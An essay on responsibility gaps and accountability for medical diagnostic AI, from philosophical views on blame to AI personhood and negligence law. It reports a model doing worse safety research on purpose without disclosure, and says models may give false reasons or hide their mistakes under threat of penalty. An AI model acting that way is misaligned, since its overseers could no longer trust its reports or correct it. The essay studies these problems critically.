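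Daniel Tigard replies that there is no gap to fill. Danaher (2022) explains in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that Tigard thinks the demand to blame someone is mistaken if nobody is a fitting target for blame. That seems correct for the cancer with a 2% rating. The patient has suffered a terrible misfortune, but nobody deserves blame for it. She may still want an explanation, compensation and assurance that the hospital will look into what happened, and Tigard's reply does not provide those.

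### Van den Hoven's "epistemic enslavement"

In 1998, the philosopher Jeroen van den Hoven gave a different reason for excusing the users of expert systems. He argued that some are "epistemically enslaved", meaning that they depend on a system they cannot question and must act on its output. On Rooksby's account, users are enslaved if they have good reason to trust the system, cannot assess its answers, and work in what van den Hoven calls an epistemic niche. The table shows the four conditions that define such a niche.

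| Condition | What it means | Whether it holds for the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Inscrutability | Nobody can follow everything the computers do | Yes, for most learned systems |
| Pressure | The user must decide very quickly, without outside expertise | In some emergencies, but seldom for a shadow on the lung |
| Error | The system may have faults that testing does not reveal | Yes |
| Opacity | The user cannot question the system as people question an expert | Largely, because of the other three |

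Van den Hoven reasoned that an enslaved user doesn't know the grounds for what she accepts, so she cannot decide for herself what to do or fully justify her actions to others. Because both abilities are part of moral autonomy, he concluded that she is not responsible for a disaster that follows. This description usually wouldn't fit the radiologist, because she has time to look up old scans or ask a colleague. It fits her better when she is alone at three in the morning with a patient who is bleeding internally.

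Rooksby objects that this sort of dependence is too common to excuse people. Most of us cannot check what experts tell us or know whether they have made a mistake. Van den Hoven adds only pressure, which is also common. Rooksby writes that, by his standard, she could be enslaved to her mechanic and even to her own glasses. If such dependence removed responsibility, people would be responsible for far less than we ordinarily think.

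Rooksby's more important objection is that enslaved users can still think and choose for themselves. An air traffic controller might see a plane heading for a runway that the system reports as clear. She may believe her eyes but act on the system's report, because it is usually far more reliable than she is. Rooksby draws here on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who distinguishes believing something from accepting it as a basis for action. The controller could argue that deferring was rational, but she could not claim that the system compelled her. This is a better defence than van den Hoven's, because other people can examine it. It might well fail for a controller who had a plane in plain view, just as it would for a radiologist who ignored an obvious surgical clip.

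Users who have little choice but to believe a system's output often still have a choice about how to act on it. Van den Hoven discussed a case in which French police officers shot and killed the driver of a car that a computer had wrongly listed as stolen. Rooksby is willing to excuse their belief that the car was stolen, but they did not have to shoot, so they remain answerable for the death. Similarly, a mistaken rating may excuse a surgeon's belief that a patient had cancer, but not the decision to remove part of the patient's lung without a biopsy if there was time for one.

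### Responsibility for accepting the system

Van den Hoven did not want to excuse users completely. He argued that anyone who takes on a task also has a "meta-task responsibility" to ensure that conditions allow them to do it without causing harm. A radiologist who could do nothing about a wrong rating might therefore be responsible for having agreed to work with an untested system.

Rooksby thinks this asks too much of individual employees. A radiologist is not a software engineer, and even engineers cannot guarantee that a system is free of faults. A radiologist who hired an expert to inspect the system could not assess the inspection. It would also be wasteful for 30 radiologists to commission 30 inspections when the hospital could arrange one. Computer systems also pass on information from people, so a junior doctor might have to investigate whether her superiors had entered something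 false.

Rooksby would give the duty to the whole organisation, which should then divide it according to what works and what is fair. Staff would need training, extra time for any checking they have to do, and somewhere to report problems, such as an internal ombudsman or an anonymous complaints office. She also notes that most people have quieter hours at work, when they can notice oddities and report them. The radiologist can carry out this duty. If the radiologist has seen the system mistake old scars for cancer five times this month and has told nobody, she shares the blame for the sixth mistake, even if she could not have detected that one.

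### A careful hospital that still harms someone

To test the replies to Matthias, imagine a hospital that tries a system on 5,000 of its own past scans, compares the results for different groups of patients, trains its staff and audits the ratings every month. In every 1,000 cases, the system makes 100 mistakes where the radiologists would have made 300. Then a scanner's manufacturer issues an update that leaves a faint pattern in the images. Nobody has any reason to look for the pattern, and the radiologist cannot see it. It causes the system to rate a woman's cancer as harmless, and the cancer spreads before anyone discovers the mistake.

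Johnson argues that whether a responsibility gap exists depends on human choices, not on how complicated the machine is. People choose to build and use systems they cannot fully predict, and they choose separately whether anyone must answer for the results. She treats accountability as a relationship between people, which they can set up for any technology. She sees good reasons to keep humans responsible, because this pressures developers to make their products safe.

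Johnson's argument works well for answerability, because the hospital can promise in advance to explain every serious error and the woman can hold it to that promise. But a society cannot make blame fair just by agreeing to it. Even if everyone expected hospitals to accept blame for undetectable faults, the managers would still have done nothing wrong. The argument therefore shows that someone can always be accountable for the woman's harm, but not that someone must be to blame.

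Another reply traces blame to an earlier choice. A drunk driver may have too little control to avoid a child in the road, but had enough control earlier to decide not to drink and drive. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* uses the milder case of a driver who knows he has epilepsy, has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. He could not steer during the seizure, but he knew the risk when he got into the car. On this view, people who knowingly take a risk are responsible if the harm occurs, so losing control of a machine does not by itself create a gap in responsibility. A gap may remain if nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

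The hospital certainly foresaw that the system would miss some cancers, even though it did not foresee the pattern in the images. Since the kind of harm was foreseeable, tracing leads back to the decision to adopt the system. That decision was a good one, because the alternative was to let the hospital's radiologists make 200 more mistakes in every 1,000 cases. The driver with epilepsy, by contrast, could have taken a bus. Tracing identifies the people who have to justify the risk. If they can justify it, they are not to blame, even if they would have been to blame for adopting the same system without testing it.

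Porter reaches a similar conclusion by treating the use of an autonomous system as delegation. A washing machine follows settings that people chose, but an autonomous system takes over a task in which a person would have had to make decisions. The people who hand over the task start the process, let the system stand in for a person, and authorise it to do so. They include the developers who set the system's limits, the regulators who approve it and whoever puts it to work. Porter concludes that harm caused by the system is as attributable to them as if they had acted themselves, despite their loss of control.

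Calling a harm attributable to someone means only that other people may fairly judge their conduct. Porter thinks the person is also to blame if they were negligent, ignored moral considerations when assessing the risk, or exposed people to a risk that the purpose did not justify. In one of her examples, the manager of a well-run care home introduces lifting robots that specialists in old age helped to develop. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the robot wrenches his shoulders and wrists. The injury is attributable to the manager, among others, but on Porter's account the manager need not be to blame.

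On this account, the careful hospital is probably not to blame for the woman's missed cancer, because preventing other mistakes justified the risk. But under Porter's standard, better average results are not enough. If the hospital's tests had shown that the system was much worse than its radiologists for a minority of patients, and the hospital had used it for everyone anyway, the hospital could be to blame for harming one of those patients, because it exposed them to a greater, avoidable risk.

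Porter's account also helps distinguish the radiologist's responsibility from the hospital's. If she chose to consult the system, she is one of the people who delegated. If the hospital's managers sent every scan through it and told her to act on the ratings, the choice to delegate was mostly theirs. But it seems too strong to attribute a harm to the people who delegated as if they had caused it personally. A head of radiology who assigns a scan to a careful colleague is responsible for choosing and supervising him, but she isn't responsible for his reading as if it were her own.

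People can also take responsibility without being at fault. A mother whose small child breaks a neighbour's window may apologise and pay for it, though she could not have prevented the accident. Some philosophers think the makers of computer systems should do something similar. *The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) mentions one version of this view, called "moral entanglement". Nagenborg and colleagues, whom Johnson discusses, argue that being an engineer includes answering for machines one cannot control.

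The careful hospital should tell the woman what happened, apologise, help with her treatment and check every other scan made since the update. The scanner's manufacturer and the system's developer should help to find the fault. These duties are useful because they can begin before anyone knows who, if anyone, was to blame. Each organisation may wait for the others, so the hospital should agree with its suppliers in advance who will do what. It should also keep these duties separate from questions of blame. If it apologises in the same way for careless mistakes and mistakes made despite care, patients cannot tell which kind they suffered.

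### Danaher's case for some gaps

Danaher argues that people should sometimes welcome a responsibility gap. He focuses on tragic choices, in which someone must sacrifice one moral obligation to meet another. A doctor with one ventilator and two patients who need it will fail one of them whatever she does. Even if she chooses well, she may feel guilty for years, and other people may blame her unfairly.

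Danaher describes three ways of coping with tragic choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice was not tragic, which is comforting but false. They can accept responsibility and live with the guilt. Or they can delegate the choice, as two farmers do when they let an arbitrator divide a field. Delegating to another person shifts the burden to that person. Danaher mentions the moderators who review traumatic material for Facebook so that its users do not have to see it. As far as anyone knows, current machines do not suffer like this, so delegating to them could relieve the doctor without burdening someone else. But Danaher thinks this works only if people accept the responsibility gap and do not pass the blame back to the doctor.

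Danaher limits his argument to tragic choices and reliable systems. It therefore does not cover most of the radiologist's work, since misjudging whether a shadow is cancer is a mistake of fact, not a tragic choice. Danaher also warns that people who delegate too much may lose the ability to make moral decisions.

Where the argument does apply, an obvious objection is that managers who let a machine allocate a hospital's money have still decided how to allocate it. Ezio Di Nucci argues for this reason that people who delegate keep all their responsibility. Danaher replies that people can be right to delegate a choice without being responsible for the outcome, like the farmers who use an arbitrator. He also thinks that nobody should be blamed for the outcome of a truly tragic choice, whether or not a machine is involved. But if that is true, the doctor with one ventilator needs people to stop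 blaming her unfairly, and it isn't clear why she needs a machine.

Companies could also use machines to hide decisions for which they deserve blame. Danaher discusses the charge that Facebook did this by citing the complexity of its advertising system after the system facilitated antisemitic advertisements. He answers that people should decide openly, before delegating, whether a choice is really tragic. He would compensate people for serious unexpected harms through no-fault social insurance.

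Danaher's defence of opaque systems is harder to accept. Programming a machine to make a tragic choice may force people to state exactly how they weigh one life against another, which could make the burden heavier. He suggests that a system might sometimes be better if it doesn't reveal how it balances the options. That could spare the doctor some distress, but the family of the patient who did not get the ventilator would have no explanation, and they are owed one even if nobody is to blame.

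*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives a less demanding reason not to fear responsibility gaps. One purpose of blame is to prevent the same wrong from happening again, which a programmer may be able to do by correcting the system. Another is to affirm the value of the person who suffered, and people can also do that in other ways, such as holding a funeral. For the woman whose cancer was missed, a thorough investigation and an honest apology could serve much of the purpose of blame.

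### The moral crumple zone

People may still blame someone when nobody deserves it, and the easiest person to blame is usually the one nearest to the accident. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this person's position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, this person absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its owners. Danaher cites her warning that users of autonomous driving systems may take the blame although they typically have no say in how the systems are designed or run.

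A radiologist who must approve a system's ratings could easily be blamed for errors she could not detect. If she reviews 10,000 ratings a year and the system gets 2% of them wrong, she will see 200 mistakes. Perhaps a careful reader with the same information and few seconds per scan could catch 50 of them. It would be unfair to blame her for the other 150, even though she approved those too. She can't protect herself by overriding the system more often, because she would then be to blame for many of the new mistakes.

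*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* makes this danger worse by calling the user "the most obvious culprit" when an autonomous weapon or car kills someone. Its example of a user is the commander who decides to deploy the weapon. The hospital's equivalent is the manager who buys the system, but the radiologist also uses it and may have had no part in buying it. Investigators should therefore ask what the radiologist could have noticed in the time she had, and then who gave her so little time.

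The opposite mistake is to excuse her too readily, which could turn the system into the "moral buffer" that Cummings feared. A hospital could avoid both mistakes by showing other radiologists a sample of the missed errors, mixed with ordinary scans and under the same time limit. She may have been careless if most of them catch an error she missed, but blaming her would be unfair if hardly any do.

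### An impossibility theorem about accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that in some groups of people and AI agents, no fair way of dividing responsibility among individuals exists. They require any division to meet four conditions:

- Only those who helped to cause an outcome can be responsible for it.
- Nobody's share of responsibility can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome.
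- At least one share must be large enough to matter.
- All the shares must add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only to groups that contain a loop in which people and machines influence one another. A doctor might correct a diagnostic program, which then changes its advice to a treatment program, which in turn advises the doctor. Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each machine's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One represents how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest result for any machine in the loop, and *n* the number of people and machines in it. They argue that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − *a*, so the shares can add up to at most

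*n* × (1 − *a*).

If the machines' autonomy is *a*, each of the *n* members of a loop can have at most 1 − *a* of the responsibility. Their combined maximum, *n*(1 − *a*), is less than 1 when *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is about 0.67 in a loop of three. If *a* is 0.7, each of the three can have at most 30% of the responsibility, which leaves at least 10% that belongs to nobody. More audits or explanations would help only if they made the machines less autonomous.

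The theorem also rests on three technical assumptions. Each machine's behaviour must be a mixture of what its supervisor would do and what it does independently. Anyone who affects an outcome must have some ability to foresee it, and anyone who can foresee it must have some effect on it. The loop must settle into a stable pattern. Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 simulated groups, but they acknowledge that this shows only that the model is internally consistent.

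Most specialist practice falls outside the theorem. If the system rates a scan and the radiologist then reviews the rating, influence runs in one direction, so there is no loop. Tibebu and Shemtaga's own medical example contains a loop of three, but its lowest autonomy score is 0.175, far below the threshold. Loops could become more common as doctors and language models revise their answers in response to each other. The threshold for a loop of two is only 0.5, but a model whose suggestions need a doctor's approval to take effect would probably score well below it.

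The conditions themselves are also doubtful. Under the rule about foresight, a drunk driver who knew he had a 1% chance of killing someone could bear at most 1% of the responsibility for a death. Even when no machine is involved, this rule conflicts with the requirement that shares of responsibility add up to 100%. Suppose a surgeon works alone, and 2% of patients suffer a certain complication however carefully she operates. She can bear at most 2% of the responsibility when it happens, and nobody else is there to bear the other 98%. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid this result below their threshold by requiring that the contributors' chances of foreseeing the outcome add up to at least 100%, which often won't be true of rare accidents.

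If responsibility is not a fixed amount, as Ladd argued, there is no total to divide. There also need not be any blame to share when a careful surgeon's patient suffers an unavoidable complication. Tibebu and Shemtaga themselves note that the impossibility disappears if a group as a whole can be responsible, as some Confucian and African traditions allow. A hospital could accept responsibility as a whole and still name one doctor to explain to the patient what went wrong.

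## Whether a machine can be held accountable

When an expert system misses a cancer that no careful person would have caught, there may be nobody to blame, so people may want to hold the system itself accountable. Researchers define accountability in many ways. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions a review of 217 articles about non-governmental organisations that found 113 conceptions of it. But most conceptions include the three parts that *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) finds in Magna Carta, the 1215 charter that limited the English king's power. Barons could question the king about an offence, discuss it with him, and use force if he did not put it right.

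### What accountability demands

Suppose the woman whose cancer the hospital's system missed after a scanner update wants to hold the system accountable. She would want it to give its real reasons, respond to criticism, change its conduct, suffer a sanction and make amends. The table compares a program that only rates scans with a large language model that can also discuss them.

| Demand | Program that rates scans | Large language model |
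|---|---|---|
| Give its real reasons | Cannot | Can write reasons, but they may not be the real ones |
| Respond to criticism | Cannot | Can, but may also give way to bad arguments |
| Change its conduct | Only if the developer retrains it | Within a conversation, and for longer if it has a memory |
| Suffer a sanction | People can switch it off, but it has no apparent stake in staying on | Could lose money or access, if it had goals that needed them |
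| Make amends | Could reread old scans after a repair | Could also pay, if it held money, but can only appear to apologise |

A language model may give medically sound reasons that don't describe how it reached its answer. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so, which is a reason not to take a model's account of itself on trust. *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (List, 2021) describes a proposal by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka for an "ethical black box" that would record a system's inputs and internal states, as a flight recorder does. Investigators could then reconstruct a decision that the system could not explain. That would help the woman, although her explanation would come from the investigators rather than the system.

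Kun complains that people too often cannot question AI or discuss its actions with it. This is true of the program that rates scans, but a language model will answer questions for as long as anyone asks them. However, a plausible argument for a wrong diagnosis can also change its answer. Researchers could measure this by giving a model good objections to its wrong answers and bad objections to its right ones. If it dropped 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, it would be responding mostly to the quality of the objections. If it dropped 60% of both, it would be yielding to objections regardless of their quality.

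Cranefield and Oren cite research on public services that lists four forms of amends: correcting the error, compensating the victim, guaranteeing that it will not happen again, and sanctioning whoever was responsible. A repaired system could reread every scan made since the update, which would do more for other patients than an apology. But it could not guarantee its future conduct, because its developer decides what goes into the next version. An apology from a language model has the same weakness and may not express any regret.

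### The argument against machine accountability

Critics of machine accountability usually appeal to what machines lack. Their argument has this form:

1. Nobody can be accountable for an action without understanding why it was wrong.
2. Nobody can be accountable without having something to lose.
3. Machines do not understand right and wrong.
4. Machines have nothing to lose.
5. Machines therefore cannot be accountable.

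The conclusion follows from the two premises about understanding, and separately from the two about loss. Anyone who thinks a machine can be held accountable must therefore reject at least one premise in each pair.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Stahl's argument that computers cannot understand moral statements, because understanding them requires sharing the way of life in which people use them. It also cites Sparrow and Asaro, who argue that nobody can punish machines because machines cannot suffer. *No One to Blame* (2026) adds that AI systems have no concept of punishment and cannot learn from sanctions. The claim about learning is doubtful, since developers routinely train systems with feedback on their mistakes, and a system can learn from correction without knowing that anyone disapproves.

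Answerability, or explaining one's actions to those affected, does not require having something to lose, even if other parts of accountability plausibly do. A retired radiologist who is dying may be unaffected by any sanction, but she can still explain to a patient why she misread a scan, and the patient may value that. A machine that could give honest reasons might be able to do the same, and it would then meet part of the requirement for accountability even if no penalty mattered to it.

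In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, Hakli and Mäkelä raise another objection, about where a machine's values come from. They argue that machines lack the autonomy that moral agents need because engineers and programmers give them their capacities. They maintain that machines would not seem to qualify as moral agents even if they had the relevant control and knowledge. But people do not choose their genes or upbringing either. The critics need to explain why deliberate design removes responsibility when an equally thorough upbringing does not.

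### Morality without a mind

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, reject the premise that accountability requires understanding. They call something an agent if it is interactive (it responds to its surroundings), autonomous (it can change its own state without a prompt) and adaptable (it can change the rules by which it does so). Whether something meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", meaning which of its features an observer chooses to describe. The observer then sets a moral threshold on those features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it, even if the agent has no free will or mental states.

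According to the encyclopedia, Floridi and Sanders separate accountability from responsibility by comparing artificial agents to dogs. A dog can save a life in a search and rescue, or ruin a carpet if it is badly trained. They think people can hold a dog accountable by correcting or punishing it, without holding it morally responsible. People could similarly modify or delete an artificial agent that behaves badly, even when they cannot tell which humans were responsible.

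The comparison is useful because it lets a hospital act on a fault without first finding someone to blame. But many medical systems would not count as agents under this definition. A program that waits for a scan, rates it by fixed rules and then waits again is neither autonomous nor adaptable at the level of description a hospital would use. The threshold is also too strict for medicine, because if missing a cancer violates it, every system and every radiologist will eventually count as evil.

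An essay published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute objects that a dog has dispositions of its own before people train it, whereas people engineer a machine's behaviour. That makes the machine's makers more answerable for it than an owner is for a dog. Even with dogs, people want more than correction. When a dog bites a child, the parents expect the owner to explain, pay and keep the dog on a lead.

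### What a machine would need before anyone could blame it

Dennett (1996) accepts in *Did HAL Commit Murder?* that blame requires a mind of some kind, but thinks a machine could have one. HAL is the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that turns on its crew. Dennett compares HAL with Deep Blue, the IBM program that had just beaten the chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game. He credits Deep Blue with that win rather than its chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu, because Hsu did not find the winning moves. Kasparov's teachers do not get the credit for his wins either.

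Deep Blue was what Dennett calls an intentional system, meaning that people can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. He thought this was enough for it to get credit for its chess but not for full moral responsibility. A responsible machine would also need higher-order states, such as beliefs about its own beliefs, so that it could notice and criticise its own habits of thought. It would need to know enough about human life to have at least a little empathy. It would also have to be open to persuasion by reasons and new evidence.

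Dennett did not think a machine had to feel guilt to be held accountable. The law does not excuse cold-blooded murderers for their lack of emotion, and he thought that *Star Trek*'s Spock could have a guilty mind in the legal sense. He also argued that having a manufactured character does not rule out responsibility. If engineers built a machine with a false past, it would have exactly the same abilities and dispositions as one that had really lived that past, so he concluded that the two should have the same moral standing.

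A program that rates scans is in much the same position as Deep Blue, and a hospital could credit it with finding a tumour. Unlike Deep Blue, language models can discuss and criticise their own answers. Philosophers will disagree about whether this shows that the models really have beliefs about beliefs. But a model that gives up a correct diagnosis because of a bad argument does not yet respond to reasons well enough to meet Dennett's standard.

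A machine that met the standard could also have excuses. Dennett considers whether HAL was insane, brainwashed, acting under duress or unaware that the crew could reverse its disconnection. In the case of the woman's missed cancer, the scanner update left a pattern in the images that the system had no way to recognise as a fault. If ignorance excuses the radiologist, it would also excuse the system, so nobody would be to blame even if the system had a mind.

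### The comparison with corporations

List thinks that machines could bear responsibility as corporations already do. He argues that some organised groups really are agents, because social scientists cannot explain what firms and states do without attributing goals to them. A ferry company with sloppy procedures may therefore be responsible for an accident even if no employee's fault is serious enough to match the harm. In his view, anything can bear responsibility if it meets three conditions:

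- It can judge what is right and wrong and act on those judgements.
- It has the information it needs to make them, or reasonable access to it.
- It has control over which option it chooses.

Well-run corporations meet the first condition through procedures such as ethics committees, and outsiders can challenge their decisions with moral arguments. List sees no reason in principle why a machine could not meet it too, though he did not think any machine did at the time. He would let autonomous systems make high-stakes decisions only if they, or at least their legal representatives, were fit to bear responsibility. Money or insurance might have to back that responsibility.

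Bhargava and Velasquez (2019), in *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, reject corporate responsibility as a model for AI. For a patient, the most important difference is probably that a corporation contains people. When a court fines a hospital, the hospital's managers may lose their bonuses or jobs, and they can change its rules before it harms anyone else. One of them can also meet the patient and explain what happened. A machine has no members who could do any of this. List acknowledges that people make up a corporation but only create a machine. He replies that a machine could gain the ability to respond to moral reasons through a different mechanism.

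That reply may be right about the first of his conditions, but it does not show that the machine has anything to lose. A fine matters to a corporation because the money would otherwise go to something its people want. A fine would matter to a machine in a similar way only if the machine had its own purposes for the money.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a comment on List, objects that requiring "moral" AI is too onerous when there are other ways to check a system's quality. This seems right for reading scans, since banning a program that finds more cancers than radiologists do because it cannot reason about ethics would lead to more deaths. List's alternative of having legal representatives take over the responsibility is more practical, but the comment questions whether such an agreement can fill a responsibility gap by itself. Signing an agreement does seem a poor basis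 for blame, though the agreement can still settle who will pay and who will talk to the patient.

### Personhood in separate parts

In 2017, the legal affairs committee of the European Parliament proposed making robots "electronic persons" that could be held responsible for the damage they cause. Hedlund (2020), in *När maskiner fattar beslut* ("When machines make decisions"), notes that the European Commission did not pursue the idea. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, revived it in a more flexible form, treating personhood as a bundle of obligations and rights that a society can separate. For example, an AI agent might be able to sign contracts and pay damages but not vote, without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

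The law already grants different forms of personhood for different purposes. A court can "arrest" a ship and sell it to pay people it has harmed, because ships move around and their owners may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 to recognise the local Māori people's relationship with it as an ancestor, and this status gives people duties towards the river. Leibo and colleagues would choose the rights and obligations of each kind of AI agent according to the problem those rights and obligations are meant to solve.

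Their main case is an agent without an identifiable owner, such as an online agent that diagnoses skin conditions for a small fee and uses the fees to rent its own computers. If its owner dies, nobody notices, and three years later it tells a man that his melanoma is harmless, the man has no owner to sue. If the agent had to register as a legal person and keep a deposit, a court could pay him from the deposit and cancel the registration. Other businesses would then have to refuse to deal with it.

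An agent could try to escape accountability by copying itself and registering under a new name, as some companies do to avoid their debts. Leibo and colleagues therefore want registrars to record which agent created which, and to require a deposit that an agent would forfeit for bad conduct. These measures could be effective against an agent that needs reputable banks and suppliers, but much less so against one that can get its income from criminals.

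*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a more gradual path, in which people treat an AI agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual. The middle stage is attractive because a child's parents remain involved. A hospital's system is easier to deal with than the ownerless agent, since the hospital knows who made it, who bought it and how to turn it off, so there is no need to make the system a legal person.

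### A system with its own money

Leibo and colleagues also suggest separate funds for AI agents whose owners are known. In ancient Rome, an owner could give a slave a fund called a *peculium* to do business with, and the owner was liable only up to the fund's value. A "digital peculium" would be money or insurance that an AI agent must have to cover any damage it causes.

Suppose a developer sells a system that reads 100,000 scans a year. Each year there is a 10% chance that a faulty update will injure six patients, who should receive $500,000 each, or $3 million in all. Careful testing would cost $150,000 a year and prevent the injuries. The developer pays for the system's fund or insurance. The table shows whether testing would save the developer more than it costs.

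| Arrangement | Patients receive after a faulty update | Testing saves the developer, per year on average | Worth it for the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has $1 million and nobody owes more | $1 million | $100,000 | No |
| The system has $1 million and the developer owes the rest | $3 million | $300,000 | Yes |
| Full insurance at a fixed price | $3 million | Nothing | No |
| Full insurance, with a discount for testing that matches the risk | $3 million | About $300,000 | Yes |

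Under the first arrangement, each patient gets about $167,000, a third of what they should receive, and the developer has no financial reason to test. The second and fourth arrangements protect patients better because they make the developer pay for carelessness. The developer will probably pass its costs on to hospitals. Insurance at $300,000 a year would add $3 to the price of each scan, which patients, taxpayers or whoever else funds the hospital would ultimately pay.

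None of these arrangements deters the system. It rates scans the same way whether its account holds $1 million or nothing. Nor has anyone answered to the patients. An insurer can explain how it calculated a payment, but not why the system classified a tumour as harmless or what the developer has done about it. Someone from the hospital would still have to find that out and tell the patients.

### Whether it would shield makers and owners

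If people can hold a machine accountable, its makers and owners may more easily avoid accountability themselves. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom List quotes, accused manufacturers of supporting the European proposal for that purpose. *No One to Blame* describes how companies already use disclaimers, terms of service and design choices to push accountability onto users or the AI system. People who think of a system as humanlike may help companies do this by blaming the system. Johnson worries that calling computers moral agents will distract from the people who build and use them.

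List replies that making a corporation a legal person does not absolve its directors, managers or employees, and that the same would be true of a machine. People would remain responsible for their part in operating, authorising or designing it. A radiologist who ignored an obvious error, a manager who skipped the tests and a programmer who hid a known fault would all still be to blame.

This reply is good on blame but weaker on money, because corporate personhood often does protect shareholders from a company's debts, and the *peculium* protected Roman owners in the same way. The first arrangement in the table is the shield that Sharkey feared. The second avoids it by paying injured patients from the system's money first and the rest from the developer's. They could then be compensated quickly without losing their claim against the developer.

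Other critics think people should keep all responsibility. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that every outcome of an organisation should be the responsibility of people who can make decisions and want to avoid punishment. Someone who can be punished but cannot make decisions is in Elish's "moral crumple zone". The computer scientist Joanna Bryson argues that people would not have to build machines with the capacities of moral agents even if they could, and she sees no good reason to do so.

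Leibo and colleagues answer that human sponsors disappear. An owner may die or hide behind a chain of companies, and one who can be found may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent did. That is a reason to have a fallback for ownerless agents, but not to excuse a known owner. A hospital could refuse to buy any system whose maker will not accept liability for claims that exceed the system's own funds.

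### Correcting a system and punishing it

Leibo and colleagues list four functions of sanctions: deterring others, satisfying people's wish for justice, taking a faulty agent out of use, and reforming it. Retraining reforms a system and withdrawal takes it out of use, but neither has to be a punishment. To punish someone is to impose something unwelcome on them because they did wrong. A hospital may withdraw a system that has done nothing wrong because a better one is available, but it would be unjust to fine a blameless radiologist. Hedlund doubts that a self-driving car would suffer from a punishment, let alone understand that it was being punished.

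Developers could try to build systems that respond to the threat of a sanction. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that the threat of losing property could deter AI agents that own it. Cranefield and Oren expect a rational software agent to put more effort into the goals for which it is accountable. They report that accountability can make people too cautious, but they do not expect this in rational systems that can reason about accountability.

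Their optimism is questionable, because a perfectly rational system would respond to whatever penalties it faced. A patient might want a biopsy only if the chance of cancer is above 10%. But if the system loses 49 times as much money for a missed cancer as for a needless biopsy, it will minimise its losses by recommending a biopsy whenever the chance is above 2%. It would also have a reason to hide its mistakes, as people sometimes do when they fear punishment.

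Punishing a program is also difficult when it runs as many copies. If 200 hospitals run the same program and one copy misses a cancer, the other 199 copies have the same fault but may not have hurt anyone. If the copies were people, punishing them all would be unfair, and punishing only the one would leave the fault in the others. Retraining or withdrawing all 200 avoids both problems, and the hospitals can do it as soon as they suspect a fault, without first establishing that anybody did wrong.

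## How the law divides liability among doctors, hospitals and developers

Retraining a faulty expert system may protect future patients, but it doesn't help a patient who has already had needless lung surgery. She may need money for treatment and lost wages, which she would usually get by suing someone for negligence. In English law, as Berz explains, she has to prove that the defendant was careless and that this caused her injury, each on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not).

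The law treats practitioners as careless when they fall below the standard of care, which is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent practitioner. Courts weigh how likely and how serious the harm was against the burden of preventing it and the social value of what the defendant was doing. A doctor is not liable for a choice that turned out badly if it was reasonable when she made it. But the standard is objective, so courts make no allowance for inexperience. A new radiologist who does her best can be liable for a mistake that few people would blame her for.

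Judges rely on medical opinion to decide whether a doctor was negligent. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy after his doctors gave him neither a relaxant drug nor physical restraint. Doctors disagreed at the time about whether to use these precautions. The hospital won because a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did. *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) made clear that this opinion must also have a logical basis, so a court can reject a common practice that lacks one. The defendant won that case too, because the court thought there were reasonable grounds for not putting a breathing tube into a child who later died.

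Courts do not expect doctors to guard against dangers that nobody knows about. In *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), disinfectant had seeped into an anaesthetic through invisible cracks in its glass containers and left two patients paralysed. The patients lost their case because, when they were operated on, the profession did not know this could happen. For the same reason, a patient would probably lose a claim against a careful hospital if an expert system missed their cancer because of an invisible pattern in the scanner's images.

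### Whether the law will require the better system

Froomkin and colleagues predict that once a system is demonstrably better than doctors at some kind of diagnosis, for example in radiology, American courts will hold, without any new legislation, that providers who don't use it fall below the standard of care. They argue that patients who come to harm will then be able to sue both the hospital and the treating doctor for negligence.

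The prediction is plausible because the standard of care changes with medicine. Radiologists in 1960 had no CT scanners, but a radiologist who refused to use CT today would be negligent. Suppose a system costs $10 a scan, finds one extra cancer in every 500 scans, and raises no more false alarms than radiologists do. Each extra cancer found would cost $5,000, and a hospital that had decided not to pay for the system would have trouble persuading a court that its decision was reasonable.

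American courts have usually judged doctors by the custom of their profession, so doctors might be able to postpone the duty to use such systems by declining to adopt them. But custom is not always a defence. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Few other courts have gone that far. American courts also used to compare a doctor only with others in the same area, but Froomkin and colleagues note that this "locality rule" has waned, so a rural hospital could not safely defend itself by showing that its neighbours had no system either.

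Medical custom may be changing anyway. The American Medical Association's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 81% of American physicians now use AI in their work, up from 38% in 2023. But they mostly use it to summarise research and write up notes, so the survey is not evidence that competent doctors now rely on AI for diagnosis.

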